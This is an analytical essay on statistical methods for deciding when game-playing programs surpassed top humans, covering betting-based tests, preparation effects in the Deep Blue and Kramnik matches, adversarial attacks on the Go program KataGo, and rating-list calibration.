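The power of the test also depends on the size of the bet. With λ = 2, the bettor stakes everything, so five straight wins turn $1 into $32 but a single loss ends the betting. With a small λ, the money grows too slowly for a short match. The Generals.io program's 32–18 record against one of its strongest rivals turns $1 into $1.65 with λ = 1, which is too large a bet for a 64% score. With λ = 0.56, the best constant bet in hindsight, it turns $1 into $7.29. Both amounts are far below $20, although the ordinary p-value is 0.03.

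### A verdict about some game

Reaching $20 is evidence against the hypothesis that the machine's expected score was at most ½ in every game. If that hypothesis is false, the machine was the favourite in at least one game, but not necessarily in most of them. In the AlphaGo example, most of the money came from Fan Hui's losses, and AlphaGo may well have been better than Fan without being better than Lee. A bettor who started with the Lee match would have had only $8.54 after the Ke Jie match. The hypothesis would also be false if a champion was stronger for most of a long match but became the weaker player at the end from exhaustion.

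Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, use two weather forecasters to illustrate the problem. One is slightly better every Sunday and much worse on the other six days. A powerful test will correctly reject the claim that this forecaster is never better, and a careless reader may conclude that the forecaster is better overall.

They therefore offer a test of the average expected score over the games played so far. For a match, its e-value is

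exp(λS − (−ln(1 − λ) − λ)V),

where λ is now between 0 and 1, and S is the number of points the machine has scored above an even result. V is the sum of the squared differences between each result and a forecast made before the game. If the forecast is always an even score, every decisive game adds ¼ to V and draws add nothing.

Obscuro scored 6 points above even and had V = 5, so its e-value is at most 7.8, even if the evaluator chooses λ with hindsight. For Ataraxos, with S = 7 and V = 4, the maximum is 19. Neither reaches 20, although forecasts that adapted to the results could do somewhat better. Twenty one-sided games are therefore enough to show that the machine was the favourite at some point, but on this test they do not show that it was the favourite on average. The two claims are the same if the evaluator assumes that neither side's strength changed, but that assumption is easier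 to defend for a frozen program than for the human playing it.

### Checking a posterior after every game

A Bayesian posterior doesn't depend on why the games stopped. If two evaluators start from the same prior and see the same 4–1 record, they should reach the same posterior even if one planned five games and the other planned to stop at the fourth win. Some statisticians conclude that Bayesians can check the score as often as they like.

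Bayesians can stop at any time and their posterior will still be the correct update of the prior, but repeated checking inflates false alarms. Suppose an evaluator starts from the uniform prior and stops as soon as the probability that the machine is stronger reaches 95%. Four straight wins are enough, since they give 97%. If the machine is exactly as strong as the champion, the evaluator will wrongly declare it stronger within twenty games about 17% of the time. The evaluator who checked p-values makes this mistake less often, because the p-value takes one more win to reach its threshold.

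The 95% is accurate if the machines' true shares of decisive games are spread evenly from 0 to 1. In that case, at least 95% of the machines declared stronger will be stronger, whatever the stopping rule. But if most challengers are slightly weaker than the champion, as one would expect in the years before machines overtake people, far more of those declarations will be wrong. In their simulated trials with twenty looks, Sokolova and Sokolov had to raise the required posterior probability from 0.975 to about 0.998 to bring false alarms back to 2.5%. Power was then 69%, slightly lower than with the e-value test.

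Evaluators can also build prior beliefs into the bets. Someone unsure of the machine's lead can split the starting dollar evenly among all values of λ from 0 to 2, which is equivalent to a uniform prior on the machine's share of decisive games between ½ and 1. On Obscuro's record, the dollar then grows to $20.50, just enough to pass, without anyone guessing the machine's lead in advance. Chugg and colleagues note that a Bayes factor, the average likelihood under one hypothesis divided by that under another, is always an e-value when the hypothesis under test specifies a single set of probabilities. If the prior is badly wrong, the bettor's money grows more slowly, but the probability of a false alarm is still at most 5%.

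## How far can preparation change the result?

Part of a match score may come from what each side could study or change beforehand, rather than from playing strength. The calculations so far have not accounted for this preparation effect, which can favour either side. In 1997 IBM's team could study hundreds of Kasparov's games, while he had no recent Deep Blue games to prepare from.

The definition needs a baseline because champions also prepare for each other, and their ratings already reflect their skill at doing so. A practical test is whether an advantage would carry over to a different opponent of the same strength. Better rook placement would carry over because it helps a program against everyone, while a stored reply to one champion's favorite opening would not help against a player who avoids that opening.

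### What each side could study and change

The organizers of chess matches changed the conditions almost every time.

| Match | What the human could study | What the machine's team could change |
|---|---|---|
| Kasparov–Deep Blue, 1996 | The match games as they were played | Anything, at any time |
| Kasparov–Deep Blue, 1997 | The 1996 games and exhibitions by a smaller version | Anything, at any time |
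| Kramnik–Deep Fritz, 2002 | A copy of the program, for several months | Nothing after a date before the first game |
| Kasparov–Deep Junior, 2003 | An older copy of the program | Anything between games |
| Kramnik–Deep Fritz, 2006 | A copy, for about six weeks | Only limited updates to the opening book |

In 1996 Kasparov lost the first game to Deep Blue. Schaeffer and Plaat (1997), in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, write that he then studied the program's play, found weaknesses and used them to win three of the other five games. According to *Rules*, IBM's public summary of the contract, the company could replace any hardware or software during play, provided that nobody worked in the playing hall on Kasparov's turn, but it made little use of this freedom. IBM's Murray Campbell said in *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*, a Scientific American interview held three weeks after the match,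 that the team had been very conservative about changes because it had no time to test them.

Kasparov's only loss in the six-game 1996 match came in the first game, but that does not prove he learned during the match. If his chances had been the same in every game, his one loss would still have come first one time in six by luck. In 1997 his only win came in the first game, and for the same reason this does not prove that IBM's adjustments to the program between games helped.

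The clause about replacing hardware and software was almost the same in 1997 as in 1996. Yergin (2005) posted the 1997 rules on a computer chess forum in *A Blast from the past* and called this clause revealing. But Kasparov had won the 1996 match under the earlier version, so the difference in 1997 was how much IBM used it.

The conditions of the 2002 match favoured Kramnik instead. He had months to practise against the frozen program, and he could adjourn any game that went beyond 56 moves and analyse the position overnight with his copy of Fritz. No grandmaster gets this much help against a human opponent, who cannot be copied for practice or analysis.

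A copy of the program is less useful for preparation if the machine's team can keep changing the program. ChessBase's *Man vs Computer* (2003) gives the rules for Kasparov's match against Deep Junior, and the two sides settled those rules only days before the match. Kasparov was entitled to the version from the program's latest official competition or the version from six months before the match, whichever was more recent. The programmers could still change anything between games, including the opening book, the program's store of prepared opening moves. Kramnik's copy in 2006 was also out of date, because the version he faced had an updated opening book. In return, he could watch the program's screen during play for as long as it was still using that book.

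Some of the advantage of having a copy of the program to practice against depends on the program playing the same moves each time. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chips, told Scientific American that the machine sometimes behaved differently when restarted from the same position, because its many processors searched in parallel. A player who had found a winning line against such a machine at home could not be sure it would play the same moves in the match.

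Preparation also depends on the player. Michael Adams, then ranked seventh in the world, lost 5½–½ to the chess computer Hydra in 2005, and commentators criticized him for preparing less thoroughly than Kasparov and Kramnik had. Whether this matters depends on the claim being tested. The result counts fully if the claim is about players who had a fair chance to prepare, even if Adams didn't use his, but it is weaker evidence if the claim is about well-prepared players.

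### The two accounts of 1997

In *IBM OWES MANKIND A REMATCH*, an essay published in Time two weeks after the match, Kasparov wrote that he had accepted the conditions and that the fault was his. He complained that IBM controlled the site, withheld printouts of the machine's calculations and created a hostile atmosphere. He asked for a new match of ten games over twenty days under an independent organizer. He also wanted to see in advance the logs of ten games between Deep Blue and a neutral opponent.

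Kasparov had also suspected human help in the second game, where Deep Blue passed up a chance to win material and played a quiet bishop move that he thought no computer could find. Schaeffer and Plaat, computer scientists who worked on game-playing programs, attributed the move to deeper search. Deep Blue had first favored a queen move that won material, but searching further showed that Kasparov would get good play in return. It switched to the bishop after about 15 minutes instead of the usual three. Schaeffer and Plaat agreed with Kasparov that IBM, as both opponent and sponsor, was paying the supposedly impartial officials, but noted that this had not bothered him in 1996, when he won.

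The sides also disagree about the printouts. Hoekenga (2007), in *Mind over Machine*, says IBM handed them over the day after the match, while Kasparov wrote in his essay that he still lacked the complete set. Joel Benjamin, a grandmaster on IBM's team, defended its refusal to release them during play, saying that nobody would expect a human player to reveal in the middle of a match every variation he had considered.

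IBM's team attributed the result mainly to a better program. According to *What Deep Blue Learned From Grandmasters* (1997), a New York Times report, Benjamin joined full-time in August 1996 and played position after position against the machine to find where it went wrong. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Feng-Hsiung Hsu* (2005), Hsu calls this "take-back chess", because Benjamin could take back his own moves until he had tricked the machine into a mistake. One discovery was that Deep Blue opened lines for its rooks too early. The engineers added a bonus for keeping the option to open them later, which counts as a gain in strength under the carry-over test. Hsu says the change had a very large effect, including in the second game.

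IBM aimed other parts of its work at this match. Three more grandmasters worked on openings in the last two months, and the project manager's list of improvements included ways to disguise the machine's strategy and to exploit an opponent who was short of time.

Kasparov's side had no comparable way of studying the new machine. Commercial programs were the nearest substitute, and Schaeffer and Plaat say he refused to believe that Deep Blue could play much better than those programs. His computer adviser, Frederic Friedel, told the Times that the commercial program Fritz found about 80% of Deep Blue's match moves within a minute or so, and most of the rest in six to eight hours. It never found about 1% of them, even with hints. Such a program would have helped Kasparov prepare for most of a game, but not for the moves that surprised him.

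Kasparov chose unusual openings to take Deep Blue out of its prepared moves, and later called this a mistake because it meant playing against his instincts. Miguel Illescas, one of IBM's grandmasters, pointed out that Kasparov played normal openings only in the second and sixth games, the two he lost, according to The Chess Connoisseur (2009). If his two losses had fallen at random among the six games, there would have been a one in fifteen chance of their being those two. Schaeffer and Plaat add that both openings were favourites of his rival Anatoly Karpov, and that Kasparov had far more experience playing against them than playing them.

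The preparation effect matters most in the last game. Kasparov allowed a knight sacrifice that was known to be strong. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* quotes his later explanation that he thought a machine would not give up a piece without a concrete gain, and that he took Deep Blue's immediate sacrifice as proof that somebody had put the move in beforehand. Illescas has said that the team did add it to the opening book on the morning of the game.

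Hsu's account makes that entry less important. He says the team had studied the same position with a grandmaster about two months earlier and found that Deep Blue already rated its own position as ahead after the sacrifice, because the new program put more value on attacking the enemy king. Other programs of the time misplayed the position and lost. If so, Deep Blue would have played well from there against anyone, and the book entry only ensured that it played the sacrifice. Neither account can be tested without the 1997 machine. The question matters because a draw in that game would have tied the match 3–3.

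The two sides disagree even about why there was no third match. IBM declined Kasparov's challenge in 1997, but *In a Deep Blue funk over Kasparov* (2000) reported that Hsu wrote an open letter in January 2000 saying Kasparov had backed away from a rematch.

### Thinking time

Time control is one of the conditions to consider because faster play weakens humans more than machines. In 1998, Rebel 10, a program running on an ordinary computer, beat Viswanathan Anand, then ranked second in the world, 5–3 in a match played at three different speeds.

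| Time control | Games | Rebel–Anand |
|---|---|---|
| Blitz: 5 minutes each, plus 5 seconds per move | 4 | 3–1 |
| Semi-blitz: 15 minutes each | 2 | 1½–½ |
| Classical: 40 moves in 2 hours, then 1 hour | 2 | ½–1½ |

Rebel's 5–3 total combines a 75% score in the six fast games with a 25% score in the two slow ones. On the Elo scale, that is 191 points ahead at fast speeds and 191 behind at the speed that counts for standard ratings.

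Two slow games are too few to establish that Anand was better, since equal players who draw half their games would produce a score at least that bad for Rebel 31% of the time. The games are stronger evidence against Rebel being equally dominant at every speed. If Rebel had a 60% chance of winning each slow game, a 30% chance of drawing and a 10% chance of losing, which keeps its expected score at 75%, it would have got half a point or less from two games only 7% of the time.

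### Why more matches like these would not settle it

Let s be the machine's lead under even preparation, in Elo points, and let p be the points that the actual match conditions added to that lead. A match gives an estimate of s + p. Playing more games under the same conditions makes this estimate more precise but doesn't separate s from p.

Suppose an evaluator thinks the 1997 conditions were worth 50 points to Deep Blue, with a standard deviation of 50. If the match had lasted 600 games with the same average score, the standard error of the 58-point lead would have fallen to about 14 points, and anyone who ignored preparation would have been virtually certain that Deep Blue was ahead. But this evaluator's estimate of s would be 58 − 50 = 8 points, with a standard error of about 52, and the probability that Deep Blue was stronger under even preparation would be only 56%.

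To separate s from p, an evaluator has to vary the conditions while keeping the players the same. Nobody did this in the chess matches. Deep Blue went from an estimated 120 points behind Kasparov in 1996 to 58 ahead in 1997, but by the end of the second match IBM had rebuilt the machine, hired grandmasters and begun changing the program between games. Kramnik's two matches against Deep Fritz were four years and several versions apart. Any split of these changes between strength and preparation would fit the scores equally well.

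The unknown p matters less when its direction is known. If the conditions favoured the human and the machine still won, correcting for preparation can only increase the machine's lead. Kramnik had a copy of Deep Fritz in 2006 and could see its opening book during play, so his 4–2 loss is hard to blame on secrecy. Niemeijer's loss to Ataraxos is similar, since he knew that the program's strategy was fixed. An evaluator who wants a convincing result from a short match should therefore settle every doubtful condition in favour of the side they expect to lose.

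### How large would the effect have to be?

When p is unknown, an evaluator can still calculate how large it must be to overturn the verdict. The 1997 score implied a lead of 58 rating points, so a preparation advantage of 58 points would mean that the two sides were equally strong. That is about two-thirds more than the 35 points White gets from moving first, and it is worth half a point in the score of a six-game match.

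The table gives the probability that the machine was the stronger player for several sizes of preparation advantage. It assumes that, before the match, the machine's estimated rating under even preparation equaled its opponent's, with a standard deviation of 350 points. The Glicko calculation used the same assumption for a new player, but the probabilities here are computed exactly, which raises the first figure from 64% to 65%. The last column gives the probabilities for Hydra's win over Adams.

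| Preparation advantage to the machine | Deep Blue, 1997 | Hydra, 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 65% | 98% |
| 58 points | 51% | 96% |
| 100 points | 41% | 94% |
| 200 points | 21% | 85% |

For Deep Blue, a modest difference in how much the conditions are thought to be worth, such as nothing versus 100 rating points, changes which player the six games favour. For Hydra, the conditions would have to be worth 417 points to cancel the lead implied by the score, and a lead that large gives a player better than ten-to-one odds. The criticism of Adams may be fair, but it can't plausibly account for the result by itself.

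An evaluator should publish this tipping point beside the score. Readers then need to agree only on whether the preparation effect could have been that large, not on its actual size.

The same p can enter the Bradley–Terry model as an extra parameter, as the first-move advantage does. Each game gets a code for its conditions, such as +1 if only the machine's side could study its opponent, 0 if both could and −1 if the human had a copy of a frozen program. The model multiplies the machine's strength by a factor that depends on the code. With the chess matches alone, the estimate of this factor would come almost entirely from its prior, because the code changes only when the machine or the human changes too. The games can be used to estimate it once some players have played the same version of the program under two codes.

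### Measuring the effect directly

A crossover design produces such data. In medicine, each patient in a crossover trial takes both treatments in turn, so differences between patients cancel. Here each grandmaster would play the same machine both with and without preparation. But nobody can unlearn what they have studied, so the unprepared games would have to come first, and the gain from studying would be mixed up with the gain from practice.

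Using two frozen programs solves most of this problem. Half of the grandmasters receive a copy of program A to study, and the other half receive program B. After a month, each grandmaster plays both programs in random order. The average difference between players' scores against the program they studied and the one they had never seen estimates the preparation effect. It does not matter if A is stronger than B, because half of the players studied each. However, practising against one program may also teach players things that work against any program, in which case the design would underestimate the effect.

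If half the games are draws, detecting a preparation effect of 100 points with 80% power takes about 75 games under each condition, or 150 in all. No champion would play that many, but fifteen grandmasters could play ten each. The evaluator can then use the effect measured for strong players in general as the prior for p in a champion's match, instead of guessing.

Match rules can also exclude some explanations in advance. In the 2003 match, the Deep Junior team had to give the arbiter a copy of the program and a log of its calculations within 30 minutes of the end of each game, so that officials could recreate any disputed position. A similar rule in 1997 would have let a neutral person check the bishop move in the second game and see exactly what IBM had changed before the sixth. Kasparov would have learned nothing from it during the match, because the arbiter in 2003 kept the material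 confidential.

### Weaknesses that preparation can find

Grandmasters who played "anti-computer" chess in the 1990s chose moves that were not the best available because they expected the machine to respond even worse. This gave them a modest edge, which programmers kept reducing. In Go, researchers have found a much larger weakness in programs far stronger than any human.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, by having it play that copy repeatedly. This opponent won more than 97% of its games even when KataGo searched deeply enough to be well above human level. By the Elo formula, that win rate corresponds to a lead of more than 600 points.

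Amateurs could beat the attacker, but it beat KataGo with one trick. It let KataGo surround a group of the attacker's stones with a ring, then surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save, and losing so many stones lost it the game. The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacker, a cycle that the Bradley–Terry model cannot fit.

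People could learn the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, studied the attacker's games and then beat KataGo in 14 games out of 15 without a computer's help. If the two had been equally strong, he would have won at least 14 of 15 about once in 2,000 tries. The score puts him 458 Elo points ahead of a program that would normally have beaten him easily, so the preparation effect was 458 points plus KataGo's usual lead over an amateur. That is far larger than any reasonable estimate for the 1997 match.

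Pelrine also prepared in a way that no champion could for a match. The attacking program could play unlimited games against a target that never changed, and he could study those games. Kasparov had no recent games by the full machine to study. In 2002 Kramnik had months of access to a frozen program, but no automated opponent to search for its blind spots.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences against this weakness in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* One was to train KataGo on hand-made positions containing such rings, another was to repeatedly train an attacker and then train KataGo against it, and the third was to replace the type of neural network that KataGo uses. Some of the defended programs withstood the old attacks, but all three defences failed when the researchers trained new attackers against each program. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were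 variations on the ring.

These attacks don't change the fact that a machine won its match. The stronger claim, that the machine would beat any human however well prepared, is false for the KataGo versions that Pelrine beat. It is doubtful for similar programs, because Wang and colleagues found that the attack also worked on other Go programs. Nobody tried the attack on the versions of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol and Ke Jie, so the claim is untested for them.

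The second claim, that the machine's expected score against the best human is above ½, depends on the conditions specified. KataGo remains far ahead of a professional who plays ordinary good Go, but an unrepaired version would probably lose most games to the same professional after a week of studying the published attack. A claim that leaves out what the human may study does not distinguish between these cases.

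The failed defences also make it risky to declare a weakness repaired because the old attack no longer works. That attack was prepared against the unpatched program, and Tseng and colleagues' new attackers succeeded because they prepared against the patched one. To test a claim about well-prepared opponents, an evaluator therefore has to freeze the final version, give opponents access to it, and state how much time and computing power they had to look for weaknesses.

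## When did chess engines overtake the best grandmasters?

Between 1996 and 2006, leading chess programs played 75 classical games against world-class grandmasters in ten events. Programs are now far stronger than any human, so these games show how soon an evaluator using each of the three methods would have reached the right conclusion.

In the table, the human ratings are averages of the players' FIDE ratings at the time, rounded to the nearest ten. The last column is the Bradley–Terry estimate of the machine side's rating from that event alone.

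| Event | Human rating | Machines' wins–losses (draws) | Machines' estimated rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue–Kasparov, February 1996 | 2780 | 1–3 (2) | 2660 |
| Deep Blue–Kasparov, May 1997 | 2800 | 2–1 (3) | 2860 |
| Deep Junior at Dortmund, July 2000 | 2700 | 2–2 (5) | 2700 |
| Deep Fritz–Kramnik, Bahrain, October 2002 | 2810 | 2–2 (4) | 2810 |
| Deep Junior–Kasparov, early 2003 | 2850 | 1–1 (4) | 2850 |
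| X3D Fritz–Kasparov, November 2003 | 2830 | 1–1 (2) | 2830 |
| Three programs at Bilbao, October 2004 | 2680 | 6–1 (5) | 2840 |
| Hydra–Adams, June 2005 | 2740 | 5–0 (1) | 3160 |
| Three programs at Bilbao, November 2005 | 2680 | 5–1 (6) | 2800 |
| Deep Fritz–Kramnik, Bonn, late 2006 | 2750 | 2–0 (4) | 2870 |

Through 2003, the machines won 9 games, lost 10 and drew 20. From October 2004 on, they won 18, lost 2 and drew 16.

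The table leaves out faster games, including most of Rebel's 1998 match against Anand, because programs got ahead sooner at fast speeds. It also leaves out slow games against grandmasters further from the top. The Chessprogramming wiki lists many of these, such as the program Zappa's 3–1 win over Jaan Ehlvest in 2005 and a series of games on ChessBase's internet server. Of the omitted events, there is the strongest case for including Rebel's four-game match in 2002 against Loek van Wely, who was rated 2714. Sonas found in October 2003 that the last seven matches between leading programs and players rated 2700 or more had all been tied, so this one probably was too. Adding a tied match would have slightly weakened the machines' early record or left it unchanged.

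### One scale for all ten events

With six games, each estimate in the last column has a standard error of about 100 points. A more precise estimate requires pooling events, which means treating different programs as one player.

The machines scored 49% up to 2003 and 72% from 2004, which corresponds to going from 9 Elo points behind their opponents to 166 ahead. That 175-point jump overstates their progress, because their opponents' average rating fell from 2787 to 2701. A Bradley–Terry fit that accounts for this rates the machines at 2778 in the first period and 2871 in the second, with standard errors of 39 and 43. About half of the apparent jump therefore came from facing weaker opponents. The remaining 93-point gain is 1.6 times its standard error, just short of significance at the 5% level even in a one-sided test.

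The first estimate, 2778, is level with Kasparov's rating in 1996 and about 70 points below his rating in early 2003. The second estimate should be compared with about 2810, the rating of the world's top-rated player from late 2004 to 2006. There is a 92% probability that the pooled machines were stronger than that, and a 68% probability that they were stronger than 2851, the record Kasparov set in 1999.

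Pooling treats Hydra, which ran on special hardware in Abu Dhabi, as equal in strength to a copy of Fritz on a laptop. Hydra won eight and drew two of its first ten games in the table. That record alone gives a rating of 3106 with a standard error of 122, and a 99% probability that Hydra was above 2810. But an evaluator would single out Hydra because it scored best, so part of that rating is luck.

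Sonas corrected for the small number of games differently. In ChessBase's *Adams vs Hydra* (2005), he noted that the usual performance rating is the same for 5½ out of 6 as for 55 out of 60. His own formula, which pulls results from short matches towards the average, gave Hydra about 2850 for beating Adams 5½–½. That was only about 44 points above the 2806 it gave Deep Blue for its one-point win over a stronger player in 1997.

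All these estimates assume that a grandmaster's rating against humans also holds against machines. Chrilly Donninger, the statistician and programmer who wrote Hydra, doubted this, and noted in *Does Kasparov play 2800 Elo against a computer?* (2003) that some specialists did far better against computers than against people. If all grandmasters played 50 points worse against machines, it would not matter, because the best human would also be 50 points worse. But the estimates could be wrong if some grandmasters dropped by more points than others. Kasparov, the strongest and one of the best prepared, played no classical match against a machine after 2003, so the estimate of how he would have done in 2005 comes from the results of Adams, Ponomariov and others.

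### Every version a new player

The new-player Glicko calculation can be applied to every version of every program. It starts each version at its opponents' average rating and gives the probability that the version was stronger than the highest-rated human of the time. That probability was 64% for Deep Blue in 1997, when Kasparov was the highest-rated human, but only 10% for Deep Junior at Dortmund, where the opponents were rated well below Kasparov. It was 40% for Deep Fritz in Bahrain and 50% for both of Kasparov's 2003 opponents.

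After the first Bilbao event, the figure is 72% for Hydra, 65% for Fritz and 13% for Deep Junior, which lost the only game the humans won. It then peaks at 91% for the version of Hydra that beat Adams. No program exceeds 53% after the second Bilbao event, and Deep Fritz reaches 62% after beating Kramnik in 2006.

These figures never reach 95% because the method ignores earlier versions' results. Including Hydra's 2004 games makes its probability after the Adams match 94% instead of 91%. The probability then slips to about 92% after Hydra scored 3 out of 4 in Bilbao in 2005, because its opponents were rated low enough that a program rated 2990 should have scored nearly 3½. Starting afresh with each version is a cautious choice for a program that its owners keep rebuilding, but it means that no run of short events can settle the question.

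### A bet that runs for ten years

If the bettor described earlier backs the machines through all ten events, again with λ = 1, a dollar in 1996 shrinks to four cents by the end of 2003. It then grows to $13.87 by the end of 2006, short of the $20 needed to reject equality. A smaller bet would have lost less in the early years, but even the best constant bet, chosen in hindsight, reaches only $19.30.

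A bettor who starts in October 2004 has $5.70 after Bilbao, passes $20 in the fifth game against Adams on 26 June 2005, and has $370 at the end of 2006. Both bettors bet on the same 36 late games, but the first has by then lost 96% of the money on programs that were no better than their opponents.

The second bettor's result is convincing only if they started in 2004 without knowing how later matches would go. An evaluator who picks 2004 today does so because the machines started winning then, and the 5% limit on false alarms doesn't hold for a bet chosen after seeing the results.

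CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954 for monitoring factory output, is one of the oldest statistical methods for detecting a change at an unknown date. Applying it to the bet means topping the money back up to $1 whenever it falls below that, so the early losses don't reduce later totals. On the chess games, the money stands at $1.27 at the end of 2003 and passes $20 on 25 June 2005, in the fourth game against Adams.

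CUSUM gives a weaker guarantee in return. It will eventually raise a false alarm between equal players, so its users judge it by how long that takes. With these bets and a limit of $20, a false alarm takes about 190 decisive games on average. The ten events contained 39 decisive games, and the chance of a false alarm within that many is about one in eight. An evaluator who could pick any starting date in hindsight would have the same chance of finding a bet that had passed $20 by luck.

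To keep the ordinary 5% guarantee, the bettor can divide the dollar in advance among possible starting dates. Suppose that in 1996 the bettor had set aside ten cents to start betting at each of the next ten events. The total would have been $14 after the Adams match and would have passed $20 on 20 November 2005, the first day of the second Bilbao event. That is five months later than if the bettor had known the starting date.

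These bets test whether the machines were better than the people they played, who were mostly weaker than the world's best. Testing whether the machines were better than a player rated 2810 requires odds that would be fair for such a player, and this changes the result completely. Against the opponents from 2004 on, a 2810 player should have scored 23.4 points out of 36, and the machines scored 26. At those odds, the bettor who started in 2004 finishes with $1.48, and no constant bet would have reached $3. The bettor lost 79% of the money on one game, Deep Junior's defeat by Sergey Karjakin, who was 14 and rated 2576, because a player rated 2810 should rarely lose to him.

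### Two tournaments from the 1990s

Programs had been playing humans in larger events for years before Deep Blue. The Aegon tournaments in The Hague, held yearly from 1986 to 1997, paired equal numbers of humans and programs. The Harvard Cup, held six times between 1989 and 1995, pitted programs against American grandmasters. *Man Versus Machine* (Müller and Schaeffer, 2018) describes both. The table gives the machines' Elo lead over the humans, calculated from the total scores.

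| Year | Aegon | Harvard Cup |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | humans well ahead | −293 |
| 1991 | −83 | −191 |
| 1992 | −58 | −164 |
| 1993 | +9 | −191 |
| 1994 | 0 | −81 |
| 1995 | +28 | −110 |
| 1996 | +29 | not held |
| 1997 | +3 | not held |

At Aegon the machines drew level with the humans in 1993 and 1994, while at Harvard the humans were still far ahead in 1995. The results differ mainly because of who played. The Aegon humans ranged from local club players to grandmasters, so parity there is weak evidence about the top players. Müller and Schaeffer say the line-ups changed too much from year to year for comparison. The Harvard humans were all grandmasters, but each side had only 25 minutes per game, which favours machines, so the humans' lead at classical speed was probably larger. The strongest machines, such as Deep Blue's predecessor Deep Thought, also did not play after 1989.

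The best individual humans beat the programs at Aegon even when the totals were close. David Bronstein, who had challenged for the world championship in 1951, won the 1992 tournament and shared first place in 1993, scoring 11½ out of 12 across the two. He was in his late sixties and rated about 2400. By his own account, he gave up a pawn to draw the program into overoptimistic moves and then attacked its king. Individual humans still scored 6 out of 6 in 1996 and 1997, when the machines won overall. Whether the machines had overtaken humans at these tournaments therefore depends on whether the claim is about the average participant or the person best at playing computers.

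A straight line through the six Harvard results rises by about 31 points a year. The grandmasters were rated around 2560, so the line puts the programs near 2470 in 1995 and at 2810 around 2006. The 2006 date is probably closer to the truth than the data justify. Six rapid events with changing line-ups cannot support a forecast eleven years ahead, and a slightly different slope would have moved the date by several years.

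### What the Swedish list can show

AI Impacts and others take their dates from the rating list of the Swedish Chess Computer Association, or SSDF. Its members play programs against each other at classical speed, and the list contains thousands of games. These games give only relative ratings, so members set the level of the whole list from games against humans in Swedish tournaments, as the association explains in *Who is responsible for "The Swedish Rating List"?*

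That link to human ratings was weak. Sonas (2003), in *Physical Strength and Chess Expertise*, quotes the association's chairman, Thoralf Karlsson, as saying in August 2000 that the level still rested on 337 games from 1987 to 1991. The best programs had been scoring worse against humans than the list implied, so Karlsson lowered every rating by 100 points. Sonas adds that about 100 newer games, against humans with an average rating below 2400, supported the correction. With so few games, the new level had a margin of error of about 55 points either way, and applying it to players rated 2800 added further uncertainty.

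The association had already lowered the ratings on its list in 1985, 1986, 1987, 1988 and 1989, according to Chessprogramming wiki's *SSDF*. Together with the cut in 2000, these reductions total about 280 points. Every correction was downward, so the errors were not random.

Sonas's explanation is that engines exploit each other's weaknesses more efficiently than they exploit a human's. A program that searches 17 moves deep finds everything that one searching 15 deep finds, and more. A grandmaster doesn't look nearly that far ahead, so the extra depth matters less. New programs also benefit from gaps in older programs' opening books. In *How Should SSDF Recalibrate*, a post on a computer chess forum, Tomic (2000) argued that the list exaggerated the differences between programs, making the best look too strong and the weakest too weak. He proposed shrinking the scale, which would have stayed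 accurate for longer than subtracting a constant.

Results against humans support the idea that the list drifted. In April 1995, the list rated the top program at 2439, according to Pribut (1995), in *rec.games.chess.computer FAQ [2/3]*. This is close to Sonas's estimate that top computers performed at 2444 against humans from 1995 to 1997. His estimate for 2001 to 2003 is 2709, but by July 2003 the list's top rating had passed 2800, even after the 100-point cut. The comparison is inexact because Sonas averaged over three years and several programs, but it suggests that the list was again up to 100 points too high.

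AI Impacts dates the overtaking to 2006 because the program Rybka 1.2 was then rated 2902 on the SSDF list, above Kasparov's record of 2851. A later edition of the list (SSDF, 2020) rates Rybka 1.2 at 2908, with a margin of error of about 25 points based on 933 games. That margin covers only Rybka's rating relative to other engines. If the whole list was 100 points too high, Rybka was at about 2800, just below the best human of the day.

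Even so, the list is useful for dating the crossing because programs improved so fast. With the 100-point cut added back, the top rating rose by about 560 points between 1995 and 2006, or roughly 50 a year. At that pace, a 100-point error in the list's level moves the crossing by only two years, to 2008. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, an analysis of how engine strength depends on computing power, uses the same list but puts the crossing in 2005, with the program Shredder 9. Its chart also shows Deep Blue at 2900 in 1997, a value the paper describes as set "a bit arbitrarily". Deep Blue was never on the Swedish list, so the list can't show whether it had passed Kasparov.

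### The rival dates

The case for 1997, the date Arbital's entry supports, rests on Deep Blue's win. Deep Blue's estimated rating of 2860 is higher than any of the machine ratings estimated for the next five events, but the error is about 100 points. If a program had pulled ahead in 1997, its successors should have won matches soon afterwards.

No engine overtook the best grandmasters for seven years. In October 2003, Sonas concluded that there was "absolutely no evidence" that computers had surpassed the top grandmasters, because seven matches in a row had been tied. That many consecutive ties would be unlikely even between equal sides. If all seven had been six-game matches between equals who drew half their games, the chance would be about 3 in 100,000. Some ties were a matter of choice. In the last game against Deep Junior in 2003, Kasparov had a slight edge as Black but offered a draw,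 which left the match tied 3–3, according to FIDE's *Surprise Draw Ends Man vs Machine Match 3:3* (2003). A tied match is therefore weaker evidence of equal strength than it looks, but it doesn't show that the machine was ahead either.

Vladimir Kramnik, who was world champion when he played both of his matches against Deep Fritz, rejects 1997 as the date. In his foreword to Müller and Schaeffer's book, he says Kasparov was "still a much stronger player than Deep Blue" and lost through bad luck and nerves. He bases this partly on running Fritz on a laptop through all the 1997 games while preparing for his Bahrain match. In positions that needed deep calculation, Fritz chose Deep Blue's move nine times out of ten, and in positional decisions its choice was usually slightly better. If half the games were drawn, a machine 100 rating points weaker than Kasparov would have won such a match about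 9% of the time. Kramnik could therefore be right, but his claim that Kasparov was much stronger needs more support than the score provides.

Kramnik divides the history into a long period when humans were better, 10 to 15 years when the two sides were close, and a final period in which computers are permanently stronger. He thinks a human could still beat a top program in 2006, with difficulty, but had no chance by about 2010. The book's chapter headings rate the machines at 2750 for 1996–97, 2850 for 1998–2003 and more than 3000 from 2004. The first figure is below Kasparov's 1997 rating and the second is about level with his peak, so the book also implies that machines took a clear lead around 2004.

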